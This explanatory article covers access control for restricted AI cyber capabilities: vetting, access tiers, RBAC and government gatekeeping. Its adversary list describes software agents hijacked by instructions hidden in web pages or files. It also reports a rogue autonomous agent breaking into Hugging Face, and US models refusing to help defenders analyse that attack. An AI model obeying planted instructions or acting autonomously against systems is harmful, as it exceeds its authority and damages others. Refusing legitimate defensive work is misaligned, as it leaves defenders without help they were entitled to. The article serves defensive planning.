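# Access control for powerful AI models: roles, attributes, temporary privileges and hardware keys

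## What an access decision about an AI model consists of

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may use what. A hospital uses it to limit which staff can open a patient's record. For years, developers of AI models used a simple form of it, in which anyone with an account could question the model and the same limits applied to everyone. Some developers now set different limits for different customers. For example, a security researcher whom the developer has vetted can get a working demonstration of a software flaw from a model that refuses the same request from the general public. This kind of scheme is called a trusted-access programme. Its levels are called access tiers, and each has its own entry conditions and its own set of relaxed safeguards.

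The practice spread in 2026 because models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability as useful to attackers as to defenders. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for defenders the same day. In April Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos and gave the model to a small set of partners. The programmer Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company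 extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations. A developer can get to know 50 partners individually, but by December both companies were taking applications from organisations they had never dealt with, and from individuals for the less permissive tiers. That requires written rules, software that enforces them and a record of what happened.

### Three checks, and how each fails alone

Identity proofing means checking that an account belongs to a particular real person or organisation, and it happens before the developer grants access. Authentication means checking at sign-in that the person or program is the one the account belongs to. Authorization means deciding whether an authenticated person or program may do what it asks. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication more narrowly, as proving possession and control of something bound to the account,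 such as a password or a cryptographic device. By this definition, a successful sign-in proves that someone has the right password or device, but not who that person is.

The example company is an invented firm used to illustrate the differences. It has 400 staff, 40 of them in security, and an automated scanner that uses an AI model to look for flaws in the firm's code.

Identity proofing is the only step that fails when criminals set up a sham security firm with a fabricated director and forged papers, and the developer approves it. NIST calls inventing a person or entity in this way synthetic identity fraud. The later steps work as designed, since the criminals sign in with their own credentials and stay within the access tier they were given. The final version of NIST's revised identity guidelines (2025) added controls against forged media such as deepfakes.

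Only authentication fails when one of the example company's programmers leaves the scanner's API key in a public code repository and a stranger uses it. An API key is a secret string that lets whoever holds it call the model from software. The company is real and the scanner is entitled to its access, but the caller isn't the scanner.

Authorization can fail if an administrator switches on relaxed safeguards for the whole workforce instead of just the security team. An accountant who has signed in correctly can then have the model write attack code. On some products, customers can't avoid this. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that on Team plans, a type of business subscription, access applies to every user.

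The distinction shows up in the error codes a program receives. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a revoked or expired key produces error 401, while a valid key that lacks permission for the request produces error 403. An auditor who finds a run of 401s should check the credentials, while a run of 403s suggests that a person or program is attempting something it isn't permitted to do. But according to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a caller who names a workspace (a compartment within a customer's account) without having access to it may get a 404, as if the workspace did not exist. No error code corresponds to a failure of identity proofing, because the fraudulent applicant's requests succeed.

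### What there is to protect

Ordinary use of the model, with the developer's standard safeguards in place, is the least sensitive kind of access. A company restricts it mainly to control costs and protect confidential data.

Trusted-access programmes limit who can use a model with relaxed safeguards, which need not be a different model from the one offered to everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations and individuals can use, as the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2. The two differ in their safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered ways of detecting the flaw. With vetted access,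 it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialised work, built a tool for running the exploit against a live address and tested it locally.

OpenAI can relax safeguards by removing the filters around a model that screen requests, or by training a model to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for both on requests involving advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with the filters removed, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained differently, completed 95.0%. For this kind of work, what a user can do with the models depends almost entirely on whether they have permission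 to use the specially trained one.

Administrative settings determine who gets all other access, so someone who can change them can often give himself any access he lacks. In OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, only owners of the whole API organisation can change the relevant setting for API projects, so owning the project is not enough (*Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*).

The weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, need a different kind of protection. Customers of a hosted model never hold them. Anyone who stole a copy could run the model on their own machines, without the developer's sign-in page, rules or logs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that controls which depend on a platform become less effective when people run open-weight models outside it, and that further training can remove the safeguards inside the model itself. RAND's *Access Controls* lists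 model theft among the threats to which access controls are relevant. Preventing this theft depends on how the developer controls its own staff and servers, and the example company can do nothing about it.

### Least privilege in the example company

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its work needs. RAND repeats the advice of the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes guidance for programmers, to apply least privilege, deny access by default, and check permissions on every request. The example company would apply this advice as follows.

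| Group | Size | What the work needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff outside security and administration | 355 | Ordinary use |
| Security team, apart from the testers | 28 | Relaxed safeguards for defensive work, such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws |
| Red-team testers, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses | 12 | The more permissive tier, for tests the company has authorised |
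| Administrators, separate from the security team | 5 | Power to change settings, but no relaxed safeguards for themselves |
| Automated code scanner | 1 program | Relaxed safeguards for defensive work on the company's own code, under an identity of its own |
| Outside contractor who helps with testing | 1 person | The testers' tier, for the length of the job |

Anthropic similarly advises its customers to grant the offensive tier to testers, the defensive tier to the rest of the security team and other employees who do security work, and neither tier to anyone else. A few of the example company's 355 developers might therefore qualify for the defensive tier, but most would have only ordinary use.

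The programmes' own rules do not always match this pattern. In Claude Console, where Anthropic's customers manage access for software, every organisation administrator takes up a seat in the tier for testers. The example company would therefore use 17 of its 75 seats, although only 12 people do any testing. It also cannot lend the contractor a login, because Anthropic expects an outside testing firm to make its own application to the programme.

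### The path of one request

Suppose one of the twelve testers wants to know whether a newly published flaw affects the company's payment server. She plans to ask GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

She first signs in through the company's single sign-on, one login that covers many services. OpenAI requires single sign-on for its most permissive tier. This step, authentication, opens a session during which her software can present a temporary secret instead of making her sign in again. She then chooses the model, turns on the switch for relaxed safeguards and sends her request.

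*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard names for what happens next. The policy enforcement point, usually a gateway in front of the protected resource, lets a request through or blocks it. The policy decision point decides which, and it has two parts. The policy engine compares the request with the rules, makes the decision and logs it. The policy administrator then carries out the decision by instructing the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

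The tester's request goes through only if OpenAI has approved her company for the tier and, separately, for GPT-6 Cyber. The owner of the company's workspace must also have turned the tier on for her role, and her own switch must be on. OpenAI judged the company after checking its business identity, and the company picked the people. OpenAI's approval has no effect until the company acts on it, because the controls OpenAI provides are off by default. If a program had sent the request instead, it would have used an API key from an approved project rather than a sign-in, and OpenAI would by default have accepted the request only from network addresses on an agreed list.

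Most access systems either grant or deny a request, but an AI model can also reply with its standard safeguards in force. If the tester had chosen one of OpenAI's general models and left her switch off, it would still have replied in this way. This makes faults harder to diagnose. A refusal may mean that she lacks permission, that someone set up the project wrongly, or that she asked for something OpenAI blocks even for vetted users.

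Investigators can use the log to sort these cases out afterwards. Anthropic attaches a unique identifier to every response from its API, so that a customer and the company's support staff can find the same call. For an investigation, the log must also link that call to whoever made it. Anthropic's older workspace keys are not tied to an individual user, so twelve testers sharing one would be indistinguishable. Its newer keys act as a named user or as a service account, which is an identity for a program.

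The location of the enforcement point also matters. Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted equally. They recommend making that area as small as possible by moving the check close to the resource. Suppose the example company built an internal chat page that forwarded every employee's questions to the model with a single key from the testers' project. The developer's gateway would treat all the questions as coming from one approved caller, so all 400 staff would have the testers' access. Only a second check on the chat page itself could distinguish a tester from an accountant.

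### Roles, attributes, time limits and hardware keys

A company uses roles to decide what access each job normally gets. For example, testers may use the testers' tier, but accountants may not. To decide whether to allow a particular request, the company uses rules based on attributes, which are facts about the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Under such a rule, a tester might get access from a company laptop but not from a borrowed one.

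Time limits determine when a permission is active. An administrator who can change settings at any hour has a standing privilege, and so does anyone who breaks into the account. Under just-in-time elevation, the administrator activates the permission for a stated task, and it expires automatically. Hardware keys are small devices that hold a secret for signing in. They are part of authentication and help verify that the user is the account holder.

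Roles, attributes, temporary privileges and hardware keys do not help a developer detect a fraudulent applicant or learn what an approved person intends.

### The adversaries

Between March 2025 and March 2026, before it restricted Mythos, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Ansari classifies adversaries by their position, as developer, deployer, end user or someone who modifies the model. Classifying them by which check they defeat is more useful to a company deciding which controls to buy.

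- A thief of credentials holds a password, session or API key that belongs to someone else, and so defeats authentication.
- A fraudulent applicant lies his way through identity proofing and then uses an account that is properly his.
- An insider exploits a position of trust to get access that nobody meant him to have. He might be one of the five administrators adding himself to the testers' group, or an engineer at the developer copying the weights.
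- An approved user who misuses access has every permission he exercises. A tester with authority to attack the company's payment server turns the same tool on a competitor's.
- A reseller passes approved access on to outsiders, either by selling it or by building a product that forwards their requests. OpenAI prohibits both, but its gateway sees only the approved customer.
- A manipulated software agent is a program that uses a model to take actions on its own, and that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or file. Its credentials are valid and its owner may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI advises customers to isolate such agents from sensitive systems and to review their actions before they take effect. It gives misalignment as a reason for caution alongside misuse, since an agent with relaxed safeguards can do damage without any attacker.

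## Deciding who qualifies for restricted capabilities

A developer that vets applicants must verify that each person or organisation exists as described, which is called identity proofing. It must also judge whether the applicant's work justifies relaxed safeguards, and a genuine applicant can be rejected if it doesn't.

### From application to decision

A company applying to OpenAI for restricted capabilities first fills out an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification firm that Anthropic also uses, then emails the contact named on the form and runs a Know Your Business check. This check, whose name comes from banking, tests whether a company is what it claims to be. OpenAI then checks the company's eligibility and suitability itself, and tells the company which tier it may use, with which models and for which users.

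Before granting access, OpenAI considers the identity check, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor concerns usefulness, so OpenAI can turn down a firm that it has no reason to suspect. Paying for a contract does not guarantee access either.

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and employee badges are not accepted. Someone applying for an organisation goes through the same check and also gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. Examining the document helps show that a government issued it to a real person. The selfie helps show that this person is the one applying, which makes a stolen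 passport less useful. A live picture is harder to fake than an uploaded one because a thief can often find photographs of the passport's owner online.

The applicant then describes the security work, supplies the evidence the tier requires and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide lowest-tier applications within two days and middle-tier applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed middle-tier decisions. It sets no target for the highest tier. An applicant who requests a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets lower-tier access during the review.

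Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, and recommends this if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. OpenAI allows another attempt at verification only if the sign-up page offers one. Its support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks that led to it.

### How this compares with NIST's levels

NIST's revised identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, set three identity assurance levels for verifying who a person is. At level 1, the checker validates basic details, such as a name and date of birth, against credible records and takes some steps to link them to the applicant. Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a more rigorous check that it belongs to the applicant, which can be done by comparing their live face with the photograph on a document. Level 3 adds an attended on-site session in which a trained agent collects a biometric, such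 as a fingerprint or facial image.

Checking a passport and a live selfie comes closest to level 2, but whether a check meets the standard depends on details such as how well Persona detects forged documents and synthetic video. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims a level in its instructions to applicants, and neither company's published procedure includes anything like the attended session at level 3.

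NIST's levels apply only to people. It has no equivalent grade for a company's registration or a testing team's record, so developers have had to set their own standards for the evidence that matters most in the higher tiers. Even level 3 would only give a developer more confidence about who an applicant is. That would help in banning or prosecuting a culprit later, but it would not show what the applicant planned to do.

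### The two main programmes

OpenAI's programme began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber. Researchers who wanted its most permissive models could then only express interest in an invitation-only scheme, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) described two new tiers, Blue and Red, whose introduction SiliconANGLE also reported. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October. The table shows both programmes as of early December. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

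| Tier | Who may apply | Proof required | What the developer relaxes | What stays forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Identity or business verification, and an account of the defensive work | Refusals of defensive work, such as malware analysis and checking fixes, on some general models | Cyber abuse, work on systems without authorisation, resale, use in products for customers |
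| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Business verification and a separate approval for advanced work | Refusals of authorised security assessments and vulnerability research, on general and specialised models | As for Blue |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, an account of the security work, a declaration of basic account security | Safeguards against incident response, malware analysis and confirming reported flaws | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference |
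| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | As for Defense, with stricter security and evidence of an established testing team or firm | Safeguards against authorised penetration testing and the development of attack tools | As for Defense |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | As for Red Team, with authority to test critical systems and a list of the work that Red Team Access blocks | Safeguards against authorised testing of systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | As for Defense |

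Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in every access tier and varies only the safeguards, while OpenAI varies both the safeguards and the models. OpenAI's Blue tier relaxes no safeguards on the company's most recent general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and gives no access to the specialised Cyber models.

Both programmes cover only cybersecurity. Anthropic keeps its safeguards on research biology at every tier, so a firm that passes the strictest cyber review gets the same answers about pathogens as before.

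Some Chinese developers have reduced their models' capabilities for all users. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot cut offensive cyber abilities from recent models before release. This avoids having to vet users and unfairly refusing some of them by mistake, but honest security testers lose the abilities too.

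### What counts as evidence of legitimate work

Anthropic publishes the more detailed list of evidence. The example company would apply for Red Team Access as an in-house red team, and would first need proof of an established security programme. This could be a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or at least a year of running a paid bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

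The company would also name the team and its lead, and say that the team has about twelve people. It would confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it would have to show that its testers are skilled, with certificates in offensive security, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

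- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive-security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

Under these requirements, the criminals behind the sham security firm described earlier couldn't qualify quickly. They would have to wait a year or buy an older company, and they would need two certified testers. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The confirmation that someone approves every test is much weaker evidence. It is a self-attestation, an organisation's own declaration that it meets a requirement, and a dishonest firm can make one as easily as an honest one.

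The example company's outside contractor will find it harder to qualify than its own testers. Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access, so he needs a registered business. If he has one but works alone, he does not meet the requirement for two certified testers and would need one of the other proofs, such as a CVE credit in the business's name. He would then need a separate approval to work for clients, which takes about a week. The company should start this process well before the job begins, or have its own staff do the part of the testing that uses the model.

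### Screening 10,000 applicants

Vetting can fail by approving malicious applicants or by refusing honest ones, and a developer must count both errors to judge a procedure. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 0.5% of them, or 50, are malicious. If the developer catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones, it stops 45 malicious applicants, approves the other 5, and refuses about 498 of the 9,950 honest applicants.

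The same calculation works for any rates. If N is the number of applicants, m the malicious share, c the share of malicious applicants caught and f the share of honest applicants refused, then:

- malicious applicants approved = N × m × (1 − c)
- honest applicants refused = N × (1 − m) × f

Screening reduces the proportion of malicious people from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,900 of those approved. But among those refused, honest people outnumber malicious ones by eleven to one, so a developer that passed its list of refused applicants to the police or to other companies would mostly be reporting innocent people.

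The next table changes the rates, with 10,000 applicants in every row.

| Malicious share | Malicious caught | Honest refused | Malicious applicants approved | Honest applicants refused | Malicious share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 5 | 498 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 5% | 0.5 | 498 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 15% | 1 | 1,493 | 3% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 50 | 475 | 49% |
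| 0.05% | 90% | 5% | 0.5 | 500 | 1% |

(An entry of 0.5 means one approval, on average, in every 20,000 applications.)

Better detection of malicious applicants does not reduce the number of honest ones refused, as the second row shows. Almost all applicants are honest, so that number depends almost entirely on the rate at which the developer refuses honest people. The fourth row is closer to what happens when a developer simply demands more paperwork. The developer stops four more malicious applicants than in the first row, but also turns away about 995 more honest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a malicious applicant could do if approved, so developers have reason to ask for more evidence in the tiers for attack work than in the defensive ones.

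Letting people reapply helps honest applicants but also lets in more malicious ones. Suppose everyone refused applies again, up to three attempts in all, and the developer's errors on each attempt are independent. Only about one honest applicant would still lack access, but about 14 malicious applicants would have got in instead of 5. In practice, the errors are not independent. Someone with no acceptable identity document will fail every time, while a reviewer who can see earlier applications may notice that an applicant's story has changed. Developers that allow reapplication therefore need to keep a record of previous attempts.

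All these rates are assumptions, and a developer would struggle to measure its own. It can estimate wrongful refusals by having a second reviewer recheck a sample of refused applications, but it can't count the malicious applicants it approved in the same way, because those who don't visibly misuse their access look like any other customer.

Wrongful refusals can hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that leading US models declined to analyse data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme. Although the refusals came from models rather than from a review of an application,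 an honest firm without approval is in the same position. Even a two-day review is slow during a break-in, so the example company should apply before it needs access.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. Ding and Anderson's report supports the point about attackers. It cites researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Catching 45 out of 50 criminals prevents less harm if those refused can do nearly as well with an open model. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, drew a different lesson from the Hugging Face case. He argued that US developers should keep their safeguards but control who gets which abilities instead of refusing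 everyone alike. Access tiers are meant to do this.

### Approvals withdrawn after a fault

In August 2026, some individuals lost access to Daybreak Blue. One user wrote in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that he had used it for more than a month and received no warning. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a technical fault was the cause and told him to reapply. When he did, the system rejected him as ineligible. Support then said it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Others in the thread described similar experiences.

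OpenAI has since apologised. It says that it corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and emailed people to explain how to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI does not describe the fault in its statement. The faulty check may have been passing people who should have failed, which would explain why OpenAI removed approvals after correcting it. We can't tell from the forum posts, because they come from a handful of users, none of whom knew why the second result differed from the first.

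The error was made worse because OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals in Daybreak verification at the time. The sign-up page may now offer another attempt, but support staff still cannot overturn a result. Anthropic invites people who have used up their identity verification attempts to contact it, and can look at the records held by Persona when it reviews an appeal. Developers have a reason to keep some details from applicants, since telling a fraudster which check he failed would help him pass it next time, but a second reviewer could see those details without disclosing them. An auditor should check that somebody has the power to reverse a wrong decision, and that the developer warns users before it withdraws approvals in bulk.

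### Who chooses the customers

The US government has helped decide who can use some models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a framework that would let officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary. Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but it also cited uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason for a phased release.

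The dispute intensified in July, when CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations got new models from both companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this included the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Quartz (2026), also drawing on CNBC, described a new government programme called Gold Eagle as a central body with authority over which partners got new models. A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases. He told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided the timing and extent of their releases (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*).

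Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may be legally free to ignore a request and still think it unwise to do so. When the administration asked OpenAI to limit Sol, OpenAI would have known that Anthropic had recently taken two models offline to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them.

In August the leading developers agreed to a new voluntary framework at the White House. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Outsiders do not know which models it covers, what thresholds apply or who is on the list of "trusted partners" that get early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says a place on that list may be one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis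 from a British defence think tank, warns that the question of who may use these models is moving out of open politics and into national security.

One reason to involve a government is that intelligence agencies may know that an apparently respectable firm works for a hostile state. Another is that a developer has a commercial interest in approving customers. But if the criteria are secret, a rejected applicant can't respond to them. Anthropic tells applicants what evidence to provide, and OpenAI at least names the factors it weighs. Officials can also misjudge the danger. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research into one of the two Anthropic models taken offline and said he found no risks beyond those other public models already present.

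The two programmes' published rules for applicants describe a role for the government only in Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every application in collaboration with it. Government involvement is easier to justify there because officials are well placed to know whether a firm has authority to test a power grid, and because far fewer organisations need that tier.

### Objections from the people being vetted

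Many of the privacy complaints concern Persona. In *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, Gioino (2026) reported that researchers had found nearly 2,500 of its files publicly accessible online. The files showed that the firm offered 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were interface code already present on every user's device, and that clients choose which checks they need. His reply addresses the alleged leak better than the checks, because an applicant cannot easily tell which checks a client has chosen or whether a false match caused a refusal.

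Claude users also distrusted Persona because its investors include Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded and which has also invested in Anthropic. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that when users of the chat platform Discord made the same complaint earlier, Persona replied that Thiel has no seat on its board and no part in its operations.

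The data is sensitive whoever owns the company, because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Under the consumer privacy policy that Anthropic introduced in July, it may collect an identity document, a photograph or video, and a template of the geometry of a person's face, Techzine reported. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum, does not train models on the data and leaves the images with Persona rather than copying them to its own systems. It also says it shares them with nobody else except where the law requires.

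In an earlier theft, in 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users from a different contractor, 5CA. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or safety teams. Handling appeals can therefore create a second store of documents, with weaker protection than the first. Anthropic reduces that risk by viewing the records inside Persona's platform, though this leaves many people's documents with one firm.

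Some applicants are excluded by location before any identity check. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and cannot approve people elsewhere, however good their evidence. It says they can still use ChatGPT and that it may add regions later. That is little help to a hospital's security team in an excluded country, which faces the same attackers as a team in an approved country. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued after the July attack that defenders everywhere, not just a selected few, need powerful models without restrictions.

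Independent researchers can apply, but only for the lower tiers. This limit matters more at OpenAI, where relaxed safeguards on the newest general models require Red. So a lone researcher with a long record of finding serious flaws cannot apply for access that a company with a less distinguished team may get. OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have Red as an exception, but individuals have no way to request it. In May OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as verification and misuse monitoring improved.

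Organisations that do not qualify themselves can go through OpenAI's partners, which include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. The partner uses the restricted model on the customer's behalf, and the customer gets the findings without access to the model. This suits a small business that wants its systems tested. For an independent researcher who wants to do the testing, Anthropic's Defense Access is currently the better option because it covers bug bounty work and includes Mythos 5.2.

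## Assigning permissions by role

After a developer approves a company for a restricted tier, the company's administrators decide which employees can use it. They could enable it for one person at a time, but business software usually lets them use role-based access control (RBAC) instead. They attach permissions to roles, such as "tester", and anyone who holds a role gets its permissions.

Assigning permissions by role saves work as the numbers grow. If 12 testers each need the same 10 permissions, an administrator who grants them individually has 120 settings to keep correct. With a role there are only 22, because the 10 permissions are each attached to the role once and the 12 testers are each assigned to it once. Adding an eleventh permission takes one change instead of 12. The administrator also has fewer settings to forget. According to *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference*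 (1999), the more links there are between users and permissions, the greater the risk that people keep access they shouldn't have.

### The formal model

NIST's *Role-Based Access Control* lists a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn as the original work on RBAC. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, then set out a family of models of increasing complexity. The simplest has four sets:

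- U, the users
- R, the roles, which are job functions that carry some authority
- P, the permissions, each of which allows some action on a resource
- S, the sessions, in each of which one user has some of her roles active.

Two relations connect these sets. User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records who holds which role. Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions each role carries. A user u holds a permission p when at least one role links them:

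u holds p ⇔ there is a role r with (u, r) ∈ UA and (p, r) ∈ PA

To use the permission, she must also have that role active. If roles(s) is the set of roles active in session s, then:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for at least one r in roles(s) }

A user can therefore leave a powerful role inactive until she needs it. The switch for relaxed safeguards in Codex has a similar effect.

Neither formula takes away permissions. Sandhu and colleagues define permissions as always positive and treat any denial as a separate constraint on the system.

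A role differs from a group, which is usually just a list of users. On Unix, an administrator can list a group's members quickly, but may have to search every file to learn what the group can open. Sandhu and colleagues suggest that finding a role's permissions should be about as easy as finding its members. An auditor can apply this test to any product, and some fail it. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) left the ability to look up a role's permissions out of its required features because many well-accepted systems lacked it.

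Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. If r ≥ r′ means that r is the same as r′ or senior to it, the condition becomes:

u holds p ⇔ there are roles r and r′ with (u, r) ∈ UA, r ≥ r′ and (p, r′) ∈ PA

The US national standard, ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (INCITS 359, 2004), requires only the basic model. Role hierarchies and separation of duties are optional, so a product can meet the standard even if it cannot stop one person from holding two conflicting roles.

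### Separation of duties and other constraints

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. If one employee requests a payment and another approves it, stealing money this way takes both of them. Ferraiolo and colleagues write the rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and no user may hold n or more of them:

for every user u, the number of roles r in rs with (u, r) ∈ UA is less than n

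With n = 2, the roles are mutually exclusive. A larger n gives a looser rule, such as one that prohibits anyone from holding three of the four roles involved in purchasing.

The example company wants the pair ({administrator, tester}, 2), which means no one can be both an administrator and a tester. Whoever grants access to the testers' tier then cannot use it, so a dishonest administrator would need an accomplice. This works only if the software enforces the rule and the five administrators cannot switch it off.

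A dynamic version of the rule lets someone hold both roles but not activate them in the same session. Suppose the lead tester also approves tests. A thief who hijacked her testing session could not use it to approve an attack. But the tester could approve her own test by ending that session and starting one as an approver, so the dynamic rule protects less well against a dishonest employee.

Sandhu and colleagues describe two other common constraints. One limits how many people can hold a role. The other sets a prerequisite for a role. For example, only someone who already belongs to a project can become a tester on it. Limits and exclusions both depend on each person having only one account. An administrator with a second account under another name can hold two roles that the company meant to keep apart.

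Role hierarchies can conflict with rules that make roles mutually exclusive, because a supervisor whose role is senior to two such roles inherits both without being assigned either directly. Sandhu and colleagues let each organisation decide whether to allow this. Ferraiolo and colleagues apply the exclusion to inherited roles too, which rules out such a supervisor.

### Designing the example company's roles

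The safest order is to start with no grant at all and add access one role at a time.

1. **Staff.** In ChatGPT Enterprise, a workspace owner first turns Daybreak Red and then Daybreak Blue off in the workspace default. All 400 people then have ordinary use and nothing more. In Claude Enterprise, members have no cyber grant until an owner adds one to a custom role.
2. **Security.** The owner creates a role with Daybreak Blue on, and gives the matching role in Claude the Defense Access grant. Its holders are all 40 members of the security team, plus any developers who regularly do security work.
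3. **Tester.** This role adds Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. Only the 12 testers hold it, alongside the security role. Anthropic advises keeping each grant in a role or workspace of its own, so that removing someone from one tier leaves the other untouched.
4. **Administrator.** The five administrators use the roles built into each product. In ChatGPT Enterprise they need not all have the same one. According to OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, Admins can invite members and manage groups, but only Owners can change workspace settings or other people's built-in roles. The company could make two of the five Owners and the rest Admins.
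5. **Scanner and contractor.** Neither gets a role meant for employees. The ANSI standard defines a user as a human being, for simplicity, and the scanner needs a project or workspace of its own. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a company's approved internal users, and Anthropic expects the contractor's firm to apply for itself.

Copying the role hierarchy from the organisation chart would give senior staff permissions they don't need. The head of security is senior to the testers, so she would inherit their power to generate attack code, and the chief executive might too. Sandhu and colleagues solve this with private roles, whose permissions more senior roles do not inherit. The example company gets the same result by giving the tester role only to people who test.

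Administrators are harder to restrict because some can change their own access. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an Admin cannot assign custom roles, but people usually get roles through groups, which Admins manage. An Admin who can add himself to the testers' group therefore gets the testers' access. Claude Enterprise has a similar weakness. Anthropic warns that anyone with full control of the "Identity & Access" settings can edit his own role, and advises companies to give that permission only to trusted security and IT staff.

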